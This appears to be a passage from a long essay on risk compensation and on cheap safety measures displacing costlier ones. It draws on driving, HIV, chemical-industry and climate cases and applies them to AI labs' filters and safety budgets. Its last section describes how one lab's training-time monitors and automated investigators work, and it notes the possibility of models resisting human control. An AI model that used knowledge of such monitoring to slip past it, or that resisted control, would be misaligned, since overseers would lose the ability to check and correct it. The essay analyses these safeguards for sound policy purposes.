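In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require new cars to have safety devices such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that without these devices, 20 percent more people would die on the roads each year. Sam Peltzman thought this estimate was misleading, partly because it assumed people would drive a safer car exactly as they had driven a more dangerous one.

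He tested the assumption with national statistics in a 1975 article. Using data from 1947 to 1965, he estimated how the death rate varied with income, alcohol consumption, driving speeds, the share of young drivers and a few other factors. He then projected the rate for 1966 to 1972 without the new rules. The actual rate was about as high as the projected one, so he concluded that the offset was virtually complete. Not all of the offset was risk compensation, since some buyers would have chosen safety devices without any law.

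The national figures suggested that fewer people died inside cars, while more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers drove more aggressively. But the pattern did not appear when Peltzman compared states with one another. His longer study from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), describes the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

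LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter in an online economics textbook, explains Peltzman's reasoning. Drivers trade some safety for what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and saved time, and a safer car lets them have more of it for the same risk. In the chapter's simplest example, the driver accepts the same chance of an accident however safe the car is, much like the lab in Trammell's model when *k* is 0. The chapter adds that we can't tell from theory how many real drivers have such preferences.

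Peltzman's work impressed many economists at first. *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described a conference where forty professors of law and economics criticized only the general limits of his statistical methods. Safety researchers were much harsher. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), an exchange with Peltzman, H. C. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to support predictions. This was a serious problem because Peltzman's conclusion depended on predicting what would have happened without regulation. Joksch also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important ones.

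Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had grouped the deaths. If more people take up motorcycling, for example, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers drive no differently. When Robertson revised the model to account for this and removed measures he considered misleading, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths.

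Later economists disagreed about the size of the offset. Crandall and Graham found some offset, but the devices' direct benefits were much larger (*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, 1984). Garbacz repeated Peltzman's basic analysis with better data and found little or no offset (*A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, 1985). Chirinko and Harper thought the offset was large enough to matter, though their estimates were imprecise (*Buckle up or slow down?*, 1993).

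Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still defended the basic idea and said his critics mainly disputed the size of the response.

### Seat belts and airbags

A better test became possible when states began passing seat-belt laws at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Their data on how many people wore belts came mostly from observers counting at intersections.

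Cohen and Einav looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt can't protect these people, so if more of them die when belt use rises, drivers have probably become less careful. In a simple comparison, states with higher belt use did have more of these deaths, as some earlier studies had found. But people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous, which would produce the same pattern even if belts didn't make drivers less careful. So Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that resulted from new laws. They then found no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

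Seat belts saved people inside cars, but fewer than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, 46 to 73 percent fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Not all of the gap can be attributed to more reckless driving, because that should also have killed more people outside cars. The government may have overestimated the benefit, or people who buckle up only when the law requires it may differ from those who already did.

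Anderson, Liang and Sabia (*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most of their analyses found no increase in deaths outside cars, but when they gave more weight to states with larger populations, three of four analyses linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars. The best evidence on seat belts therefore rules out Peltzman's complete offset, but not a small one.

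The effects of safety devices that people choose to buy are also hard to measure, because careful drivers may be the first to buy them. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State over five years, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and anti-lock brakes. After accounting for this, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips.

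This is weaker evidence of a full offset than it sounds. The researchers had no data on driving speeds, and only 16 of the accidents in their sample caused evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that early airbags would reduce the probability of injury by 20 percent, a difference of only about three accidents out of 16.

### Racing drivers and taxi drivers

Stock-car racing removes some of these problems. In NASCAR, the main American series, similar cars race repeatedly on the same tracks, and Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that safety equipment is mandatory, so it isn't limited to cautious drivers. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) studied races from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers drove more recklessly and had more accidents as their cars became safer. But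 total injuries fell, according to a summary on the racing site Jayski (2007), so the recklessness offset only part of the safety gain.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"*, compared races before and after a major safety rule. The rule required head-and-neck restraints, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, which quotes the economists' finding that serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared while accidents per race increased. Spectators and pit crews, who had no restraints, faced more danger than before.

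Andrew Maness studied 662 races held between 1994 and 2013 and found that when drivers' safety improved by 10 percent, their recklessness rose by up to 3.8 percent, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). If that means 3.8 percent more crashes, each 10 percent less harmful, total harm falls by about 6.6 percent, so recklessness offsets about 34 percent of the safety gain. Maness also estimated that the restraints, softer track barriers and a redesigned car together led to 3.6 percent more wrecked vehicles. Some of those wrecks may have happened because drivers were still learning to handle the new car.

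The offset may have been larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers took more risks as their cars became safer.

Ordinary drivers have less to gain from speed than racers do, but a well-known trial in Munich suggests that taxi drivers may still respond to better brakes by driving less carefully. Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes and otherwise similar cars did not. The fleet had 747 accidents over three years, and the cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers also rode along on 113 trips without telling the drivers why. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took curves more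 sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-conflicts with other traffic.

This is stronger evidence than the Washington study because the researchers observed the driving as well as the accidents. But it covers only one company, and drivers who don't know how to use anti-lock brakes properly may benefit little from them even if they stay careful. In the fourth year, the company made drivers pay part of their repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Accidents then fell sharply in both groups of cars, a drop that had not occurred with better brakes alone.

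### Vaccines and HIV drugs

Strong evidence indicates that vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, does not lead them to have more unprotected sex. Some parents and politicians feared it would when the vaccines became available. *Tempest in a Teapot* (Kasting and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies, and none found riskier sexual behavior after vaccination.

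One of the best tests comes from Ontario, which began offering the HPV vaccine to eighth-grade girls at school in 2007. Smith and colleagues compared about 260,000 girls, some born just early enough to miss the program and others just late enough to be eligible. Eligibility depended on birth date, so families' attitudes to sex or medicine could not explain a difference between the groups. Pregnancy and sexually transmitted infections other than HPV were no more common among the eligible girls.

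The evidence is more mixed for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Early trials generally found no increase in risky sex, but they weren't a good test of compensation, because half of the participants got a placebo and nobody knew who was protected. In 2018, Traeger and colleagues reviewed 17 later studies of gay and bisexual men who knew they were taking PrEP. Most of the studies that measured condom use found that men used condoms less. The odds of rectal chlamydia were 59 percent higher with PrEP, while the 24 percent increase for all sexually transmitted infections was just short of statistical significance.

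Some of this increase may come from testing, since men on PrEP see a doctor regularly and infections without symptoms are more likely to be found. PROUD, a British trial, avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning 544 men to start PrEP either immediately or after a year. The immediate group had 86 percent fewer HIV infections than the men still waiting, and about as many other sexually transmitted infections.

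PrEP therefore greatly reduces HIV even if some men compensate by taking more sexual risks. The harm from this is mainly other infections, which the drug doesn't prevent. A study that counted only HIV would miss them. Something similar could happen when a lab uses a hacking filter to justify releasing a model more widely. Hacking might decline while problems the filter isn't designed to catch, such as scams, become more common because more people have the model.

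### Do people restore a fixed level of risk?

Cohen and Einav trace risk homeostasis, the stronger claim that people aim for a fixed level of risk, to the psychologist Gerald Wilde. If he is right, a safety device reduces accidents only briefly, until people take enough extra risks to return to the level they want. The only lasting way to reduce accidents would be to make people want less risk, perhaps by charging them for repairs.

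Most researchers reject this because it implies a complete offset nearly everywhere, and the evidence doesn't show one. Seat-belt laws continue to save lives decades after they take effect, and NASCAR drivers had more crashes but fewer injuries. US road deaths also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017. Supporters of the theory sometimes reply that people care about risk per hour or per year rather than per mile, but LibreTexts reports that deaths also fell relative to population. Supporters could also say that people's target level of risk has fallen. That may be true, but the theory is very hard to test if the target can be adjusted to fit any result.

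Drivers also can't feel the difference between one death per 100 million miles and two, so it's unclear how they could hold the risk steady. On the website Science Serving Society, the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans objects even to the milder term "risk compensation". He argues that responses to safety changes vary more than the term suggests, and that it implies a known cause when researchers have observed only the response.

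*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) nevertheless compares a finding about AI agents to risk homeostasis. In simulated conversations among groups of agents, giving more of them safety instructions reduced harmful group behavior in English but increased it in Japanese. The result may matter for safety testing, but it concerns how models respond to instructions and provides no evidence that AI companies try to maintain a fixed level of risk.

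### When to expect a large offset

Several conditions seem to distinguish large offsets from small ones. They are only a rough guide, because they come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

People respond more to a protection they notice. The economist Armen Alchian suggested reducing accidents by mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointed at the driver's heart. It might well work, because no driver could forget the spear. A taxi driver feels anti-lock brakes at every hard stop, and a man on PrEP knows he is taking it. A girl may rarely think about a vaccine she received at 13. AI labs readily notice their own safeguards, because they build and test them and sometimes cite them as the reason for a release.

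As in Trammell's model, protection leads people to take more risk only if the extra risk also brings them some gain and fear of the specific harm was holding them back. Both conditions are truer of racing drivers than of commuters. Few teenagers were avoiding sex because of HPV, so removing that danger changed little. A lab that has withheld a powerful model from the public is more like the racing driver, because a release could bring in a lot of money and put it ahead of its rivals. A lab that was going to release the model anyway is more like the teenager.

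How freely labs can change their behavior is harder to judge. A driver can speed up in seconds. Labs mostly choose their own release dates, but a shortage of computing power can delay a release, and governments sometimes intervene, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5. Building a more capable model takes time, so labs may compensate slowly in training even if they can widen access to an existing model overnight.

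The last condition is that much of the harm falls on other people. A driver's seat belt or neck restraint doesn't protect pedestrians or pit crews, who can be hurt by the riskier driving it encourages. In Munich, accidents fell once drivers had to pay for some of the damage. Much of the harm from a serious AI failure would also fall on outsiders, so this condition seems to apply strongly to labs.

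But a seat belt protects the person who decides how fast to drive, while a filter mostly protects the public. The no-restraint objection would therefore apply to a lab that cared nothing about harm to others. In practice, such harm can drive away a lab's customers and bring lawsuits and trouble with regulators, and many of its staff care about the harm itself. The most worrying safeguard is one that reduces these consequences for the lab more than it reduces the harm to the public. A filter that stops embarrassing answers but misses rarer and more dangerous ones could have this effect.

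On balance, a lab holding back a valuable model resembles a racing driver more than a commuter, so it is likely to respond to safeguards by taking some additional risk. But even the NASCAR studies found that safer cars reduced injuries overall.

The comparison is much less useful for displacement. Most of these studies measure how much risk people take when using something, and drivers have no equivalent of a research budget to cut. The closest parallels are cases where people drop another precaution. Winston and colleagues mention parents who might leave childproof caps off medicine bottles or pay less attention to infants in bath seats designed to prevent drowning. A man who stops using condoms because he takes PrEP is also replacing one protection with another, which is a form of crowding out. But he can go back to condoms immediately, while a lab that breaks up a research team may need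 years to rebuild it.

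## How visible measures have affected costlier ones in industry and public policy

Unlike drivers, companies and governments have budgets for slow safety work, and some have had to choose between a cheap, visible measure and a costlier one. When an organization has a prominent safeguard but poor safety otherwise, the safeguard may have caused the neglect, and only this counts as displacement. Alternatively, organizations with poor safety may be the most eager to adopt a safeguard (a *selection* effect), or managers may have mistaken a good result on one kind of safety for evidence about another.

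### A code of conduct for chemical companies

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join.

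The association's members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled any member for falling short.

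*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. US law already required these plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

They found clear signs of selection. Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected or were in a dirtier part of the industry. These companies had more to gain from the program's advice and from the protection of a respectable label. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, probably because a scandal anywhere in the industry could hurt them.

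The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had little variation in membership to draw on. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

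The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have focused outsiders' attention on the companies that hadn't joined. If so, it shifted pressure from members to non-members without reducing the total pressure on the industry.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. A company joins with all its plants, so pressure at one plant can bring another into the program. For example, if New Jersey regulators push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow may become more likely to join, and joining would also enroll its Louisiana plant. The New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason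 to change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes, so the researchers could use such cases to estimate the effect of membership. This method assumes that better technology at one plant doesn't spread to the others.

A working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no average reduction in pollution per employee. Some of its analyses found that membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. In the final estimates, from a somewhat larger sample, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so this increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

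This is some of the best evidence that a visible safety program can make the underlying problem worse. The two sets of estimates differ, which is a reason not to rely too much on the exact size of the effect.

The same economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which was still enough to avoid losses of $180 million a year.

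Both results could be right. After Bhopal, companies had particular reason to fear another accident, and they may have worked harder on preventing one than on reducing everyday pollution. That would fit crowding out, but the estimates cover pollution and accidents, not what companies spent on each. The program could look like one that backfired or one that other industries should copy, depending on whether someone looked only at emissions or only at accidents.

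### When outside auditors arrived

The obvious remedy was to have outsiders assess members instead of letting members assess themselves. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required independent auditors to certify every member's management system, with renewal every three years.

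The third-party audits seem to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

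An early draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), suggests why. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and excellent paperwork could pass.

Audits of management systems are sometimes useful, though. The draft also reviews research on ISO 14001, an international environmental standard with similar audits. The two most systematic comparisons it cites found that certified plants cut their emissions more than other plants did, but another study found no such link.

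By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left the auditors less to improve. This growth in regulation is also evidence against the fear that a voluntary program will stop governments from acting, although nobody knows whether stricter laws would have come sooner without Responsible Care. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programs reduced demand for strict regulation, but lower demand may only delay or weaken a law rather than prevent it.

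The comparison suggests asking what auditors of AI labs examine. An auditor could confirm that a lab has a safety framework, a red team and a committee that meets every month, but still not learn whether anyone could steal the lab's model.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. A level indicator wrongly showed the liquid falling, and a backup alarm failed to sound. The liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The resulting explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

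The 2007 final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) distinguishes *personal safety*, which concerns injuries such as falls, from *process safety*, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP mostly measured personal safety. Its main measure was the number of recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that their rate was the "best ever".

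Process safety was getting worse at the same time. Leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died in accidents at the site in 2004, and a fire caused $30 million in damage. A low injury rate shows that everyday injuries are infrequent, but a badly corroded pipe doesn't affect that rate until the pipe bursts.

An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. In its own report, the panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) also warned that "people can forget to be afraid" and become complacent after a long period without a major accident.

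Texas City is mainly a case of misreading an injury rate, but the misreading helped to prevent a costlier response. According to the CSB, BP executives considered intervening further at the refinery but did not, because its injury rate had improved. The federal workplace-safety regulator also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rarer and more destructive accidents.

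Bonuses may have made this worse. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula included the number of process-safety tasks the site completed. Managers then dropped this item, which left the injury rate as the only safety measure. The share of tasks completed fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the refinery's process-safety manager linked the decline to the change in bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shift toward whatever earns a reward. But the whole site was under financial pressure then, so the bonus formula may not have been the main cause.

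BP also openly substituted cheap measures for expensive ones. In a July 2004 strategy document, it proposed to "rely wherever possible on more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of buying new equipment, and acknowledged that this could increase risk. That year, staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people behaved at work, under a program that rarely covered equipment or management. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

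BP might not have bought the flare even if it had put less effort into monitoring its workers' behavior, because it was trying to save money. The refinery's capital spending fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, long before the injury rate reached its lowest level, and after BP took over the site in 1999, it set a target of cutting costs by a further 25 percent.

BP's managers also had better information than the injury rate. A 2002 study warned of a possible major accident. In November 2004, supervisors were shown a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The refinery's 2005 business plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. The refinery's leader asked for more money and got back less than half of a proposed 25 percent budget cut. The injury rate gave executives one reason to wait, and the savings gave them another.

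AI labs could make a similar mistake with the share of dangerous requests their filters block. A lab might reduce harmful answers every month and still learn very little about whether its models would resist human control or whether its security team could stop a determined thief. The measure would still be useful if the lab tracked these dangers separately and someone senior had to respond to those figures.

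### Green nudges and the carbon tax

The BP case is one company's history, but experiments can test more directly whether offering people an easy measure reduces their support for a harder one. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) studied a tax on carbon emissions and a *nudge*, a policy that influences people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices much. The nudge would enroll households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out.

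In the first experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent without the nudge and 53 percent with it, according to Mother Jones' *Support for climate change policies is a mile wide and an inch deep* (2019). Hagmann and colleagues found that the nudge reduced support across six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy. They think the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with climate change at little cost.

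According to Carnegie Mellon University, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when the researchers explained either how little the nudge would achieve or how the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. People who learned that the nudge had a small effect were no less likely to support the nudge. This is encouraging because policymakers can keep a partial measure and avoid the displacement by being honest about how small its effect is.

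Of the cases here, this is the clearest demonstration that a cheap measure can reduce people's support for a costly one. But it concerns only the support people reported to researchers, and no legislature dropped a carbon tax because of the nudge.

The loss of support matters to the extent that it makes the tax less likely to pass. Suppose a carbon tax would reduce emissions by 20 units and the nudge would reduce them by 1. If the nudge makes the tax 3 percentage points less likely to pass, the expected loss is 0.6 units, so the nudge still lowers expected emissions. If it makes the tax more than 5 percentage points less likely to pass, it does more harm than good. In a country where the tax has no chance of passing, the nudge displaces nothing, however many supporters the tax loses.

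Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater later argued more broadly, in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), that behavioral scientists, including themselves, had put too much effort into changing how individuals behave within existing rules (the "i-frame") and had got small results. Policies in the "s-frame" change the rules themselves, through taxes, laws and institutions. Chater and Loewenstein add that companies opposed to regulation have encouraged the emphasis on individuals. BP, for instance, helped to popularize the personal carbon footprint, which directs attention to customers' habits and away from oil production.

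Critics reply that the two kinds of policy often work together. British employers, for example, have to enroll most of their workers in a pension unless the worker opts out, which is a nudge that depends on a law. Voters also dislike new taxes and industries lobby against them, so it's hard to blame nudges for the absence of carbon taxes. The economist Richard Thaler, who helped develop the idea of nudging, complained in 2017 that people who warned of crowding out had no evidence for it. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, an account by the researchers behind the carbon-tax experiments, gives this lack of evidence as their reason for starting.

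The experiments address Thaler's complaint by showing that the effect can occur, but they don't establish the larger historical claim. For that, Chater and Loewenstein would need to show that governments which adopted more nudges passed fewer taxes and regulations than they otherwise would have. Governments that were already reluctant to regulate may find nudges attractive, which would again be a selection effect.

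### Geoengineering and emissions cuts

Climate researchers have a similar worry about technologies that could limit warming without cutting emissions. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space. If people expect either to solve the problem later, they may do less to cut emissions now. Researchers call this *mitigation deterrence*.

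Experiments with the public have given conflicting results. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults. Reading about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon from the air, made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for policies to cut emissions. Reading about planting forests did not have this indirect effect, and it increased support among conservatives.

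In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz found that people paid for more emissions reductions, rather than less, after hearing about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. They gave more than 650 participants in Germany a chance to pay for reductions and told only some of them about the proposal beforehand. Those who were told paid for more, apparently because they saw the spraying as a threat. The choices involved real money, so they are better evidence of behavior than survey answers, but the study measured only a single decision.

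These findings are compatible if people respond to how alarming a remedy seems. They may find a machine that removes carbon reassuring but take a plan to dim the sun as a sign that the situation is desperate. This fits the earlier argument that a filter can ease concern about an AI model while an alarming red-team result raises it.

Fear that a measure will deter other efforts can also do damage when it doesn't deter them. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes a game in which groups tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group, the leader, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the rest decided how much to contribute to other efforts. The contributors kept contributing when their leader used geoengineering. But leaders expected them to contribute less and so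 avoided it, even though using it would have left everyone better off. A lab or regulator that rejected a good filter only because it might weaken other safety work could make the same error.

This evidence all concerns individuals, but the more serious worry is about governments and companies that build promises of future carbon removal into their plans. In *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (2020), McLaren estimated that several kinds of deterrence could together add as much as 1.4°C of warming, though he called this a preliminary estimate of what might happen. The studies of the public show that deterrence is possible but far from automatic, and its effect on governments remains largely unmeasured.

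### What separated substitution from improvement

Nuclear power offers the best contrast with Responsible Care. American nuclear companies set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which King and Lenox cite as an apparently successful example of self-regulation. The institute could call on a federal regulator with the power to close a plant. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A chemical company that neglected Responsible Care mainly risked some embarrassment in front of other executives.

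King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists features of programs that work: members face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, someone impartial checks compliance, and members can revise the rules as conditions change. In the later years of Responsible Care, impartial checks of management systems did not noticeably reduce emissions or accidents. This suggests that an audit is more likely to help if it measures the harm itself, or at least the condition of the equipment that prevents it, and if the company faces consequences for a bad result.

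Audits and penalties are only part of the explanation. Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents before it had either one, perhaps because companies could learn from one another how to prevent accidents and had their own reasons to want fewer. Nuclear power also involved fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition among them. AI also has only a handful of leading developers, but they compete intensely.

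Good measures of slower safety work also matter. The Texas City refinery tracked unfinished process-safety tasks, but the figure no longer affected anyone's bonus, and executives focused more on injuries. After the explosion, companies made some of the costlier changes. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* (2025) reports that the industry has improved its placement of trailers, where the Texas City victims were working, and has adopted a standard on worker fatigue.

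An AI lab could apply the same lessons before a disaster. It could publish how much of each danger its filters leave in place, as the carbon-tax researchers did with their nudge. It could also set separate targets for alignment and security that a good filter score could not meet. An outside evaluator would need to test the models and security directly, and a failed test would have to delay something the lab wanted to do.

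## What labs spend on safety, and what the figures can show

A lab's budget would show whether it had moved people from alignment research to filters, but labs publish little about how they divide their money, staff and computing power. The available figures come from a few company disclosures and outsiders' estimates. Safety research seems to get a small share at the leading labs, though it's harder to tell whether filters and monitors are the reason.

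### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how it divides its *compute*, the computing power of its AI chips. Safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking compute, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes one reason for choosing compute, which is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

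Anthropic counted safety research narrowly. It left out work that advances both safety and capability, and there could be a lot of it. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. The company also left out the compute it uses for safety classifiers, such as those that guard Claude Fable 5.

The 6 percent figure is more useful for studying displacement because it leaves out the classifiers. If Anthropic had combined filters and research, the total could have stayed the same while filters replaced research. Still, the figure isn't a pure measure of structural safety work, since safety research can include research on better filters.

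Safety's share of compute may also understate the effort. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a large research team can use a small share of the chips. An independent board with the power to halt a release is also structural safety work, and it needs almost no compute. A single week is also a short sample. If a big training run started that week, safety's share would fall even if no one had cut safety research.

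News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 and 吕's (2026) *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* describe it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. Safety would then get twice its usual share where AI does the research, which would be mildly encouraging as that kind of research grows. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it would not measure safety work.

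A small share of Anthropic's compute can still cost a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and the July week was typical, safety research would have received just under $600 million that quarter. The real amount is lower, because Anthropic also uses its compute to serve customers.

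At that rate of growth, the share of spending that goes to safety can easily fall while the amount rises. If a lab quadrupled its total spending in a year and halved the share for safety research, it would still spend twice as much on that research as before. Both would be telling the truth if a critic said the lab had halved its commitment to safety and the lab said it had doubled it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

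In August 2026, after a security incident and worrying test results, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. It estimated that the monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the compute used to generate the monitored output, not counting the compute used to adjust the models.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and for evaluations, whenever the model is at least as capable as its Sol model and can use tools. For Astra, the unreleased model that might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI requires it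 for all inference with tools. The cost varies substantially between workloads.

| | Anthropic's 6 percent | OpenAI's 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| What the company counted | Compute for safety research | Extra compute for monitoring |
| What it divided this by | All compute for AI research and development | Only the inference compute it monitors |
| Period | July 13–20, 2026 | A general estimate from August 2026 |
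| What it left out | Safety classifiers, and work that also advances capability | Alignment research, and safeguards other than monitoring |

OpenAI does not necessarily spend more than three times as much of its compute on safety, because the overhead is a percentage of the compute it monitors, not of all its compute. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research, and 10 of them are inference that it monitors. A 20 percent overhead then adds 2 units, or about 2 percent of the new total. If the lab monitored 50 units instead, the overhead would be 10 units, or about 9 percent of the new total. To do this calculation for OpenAI, outsiders would need to know how much of its compute it monitors. The result would still not include what OpenAI spends on alignment research.

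OpenAI's monitoring adds a fifth to the compute needed for the work it covers, so it could plausibly take chips away from other projects, unlike Anthropic's newer filter, which needs very little compute. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so it bears the cost itself, at least for now (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

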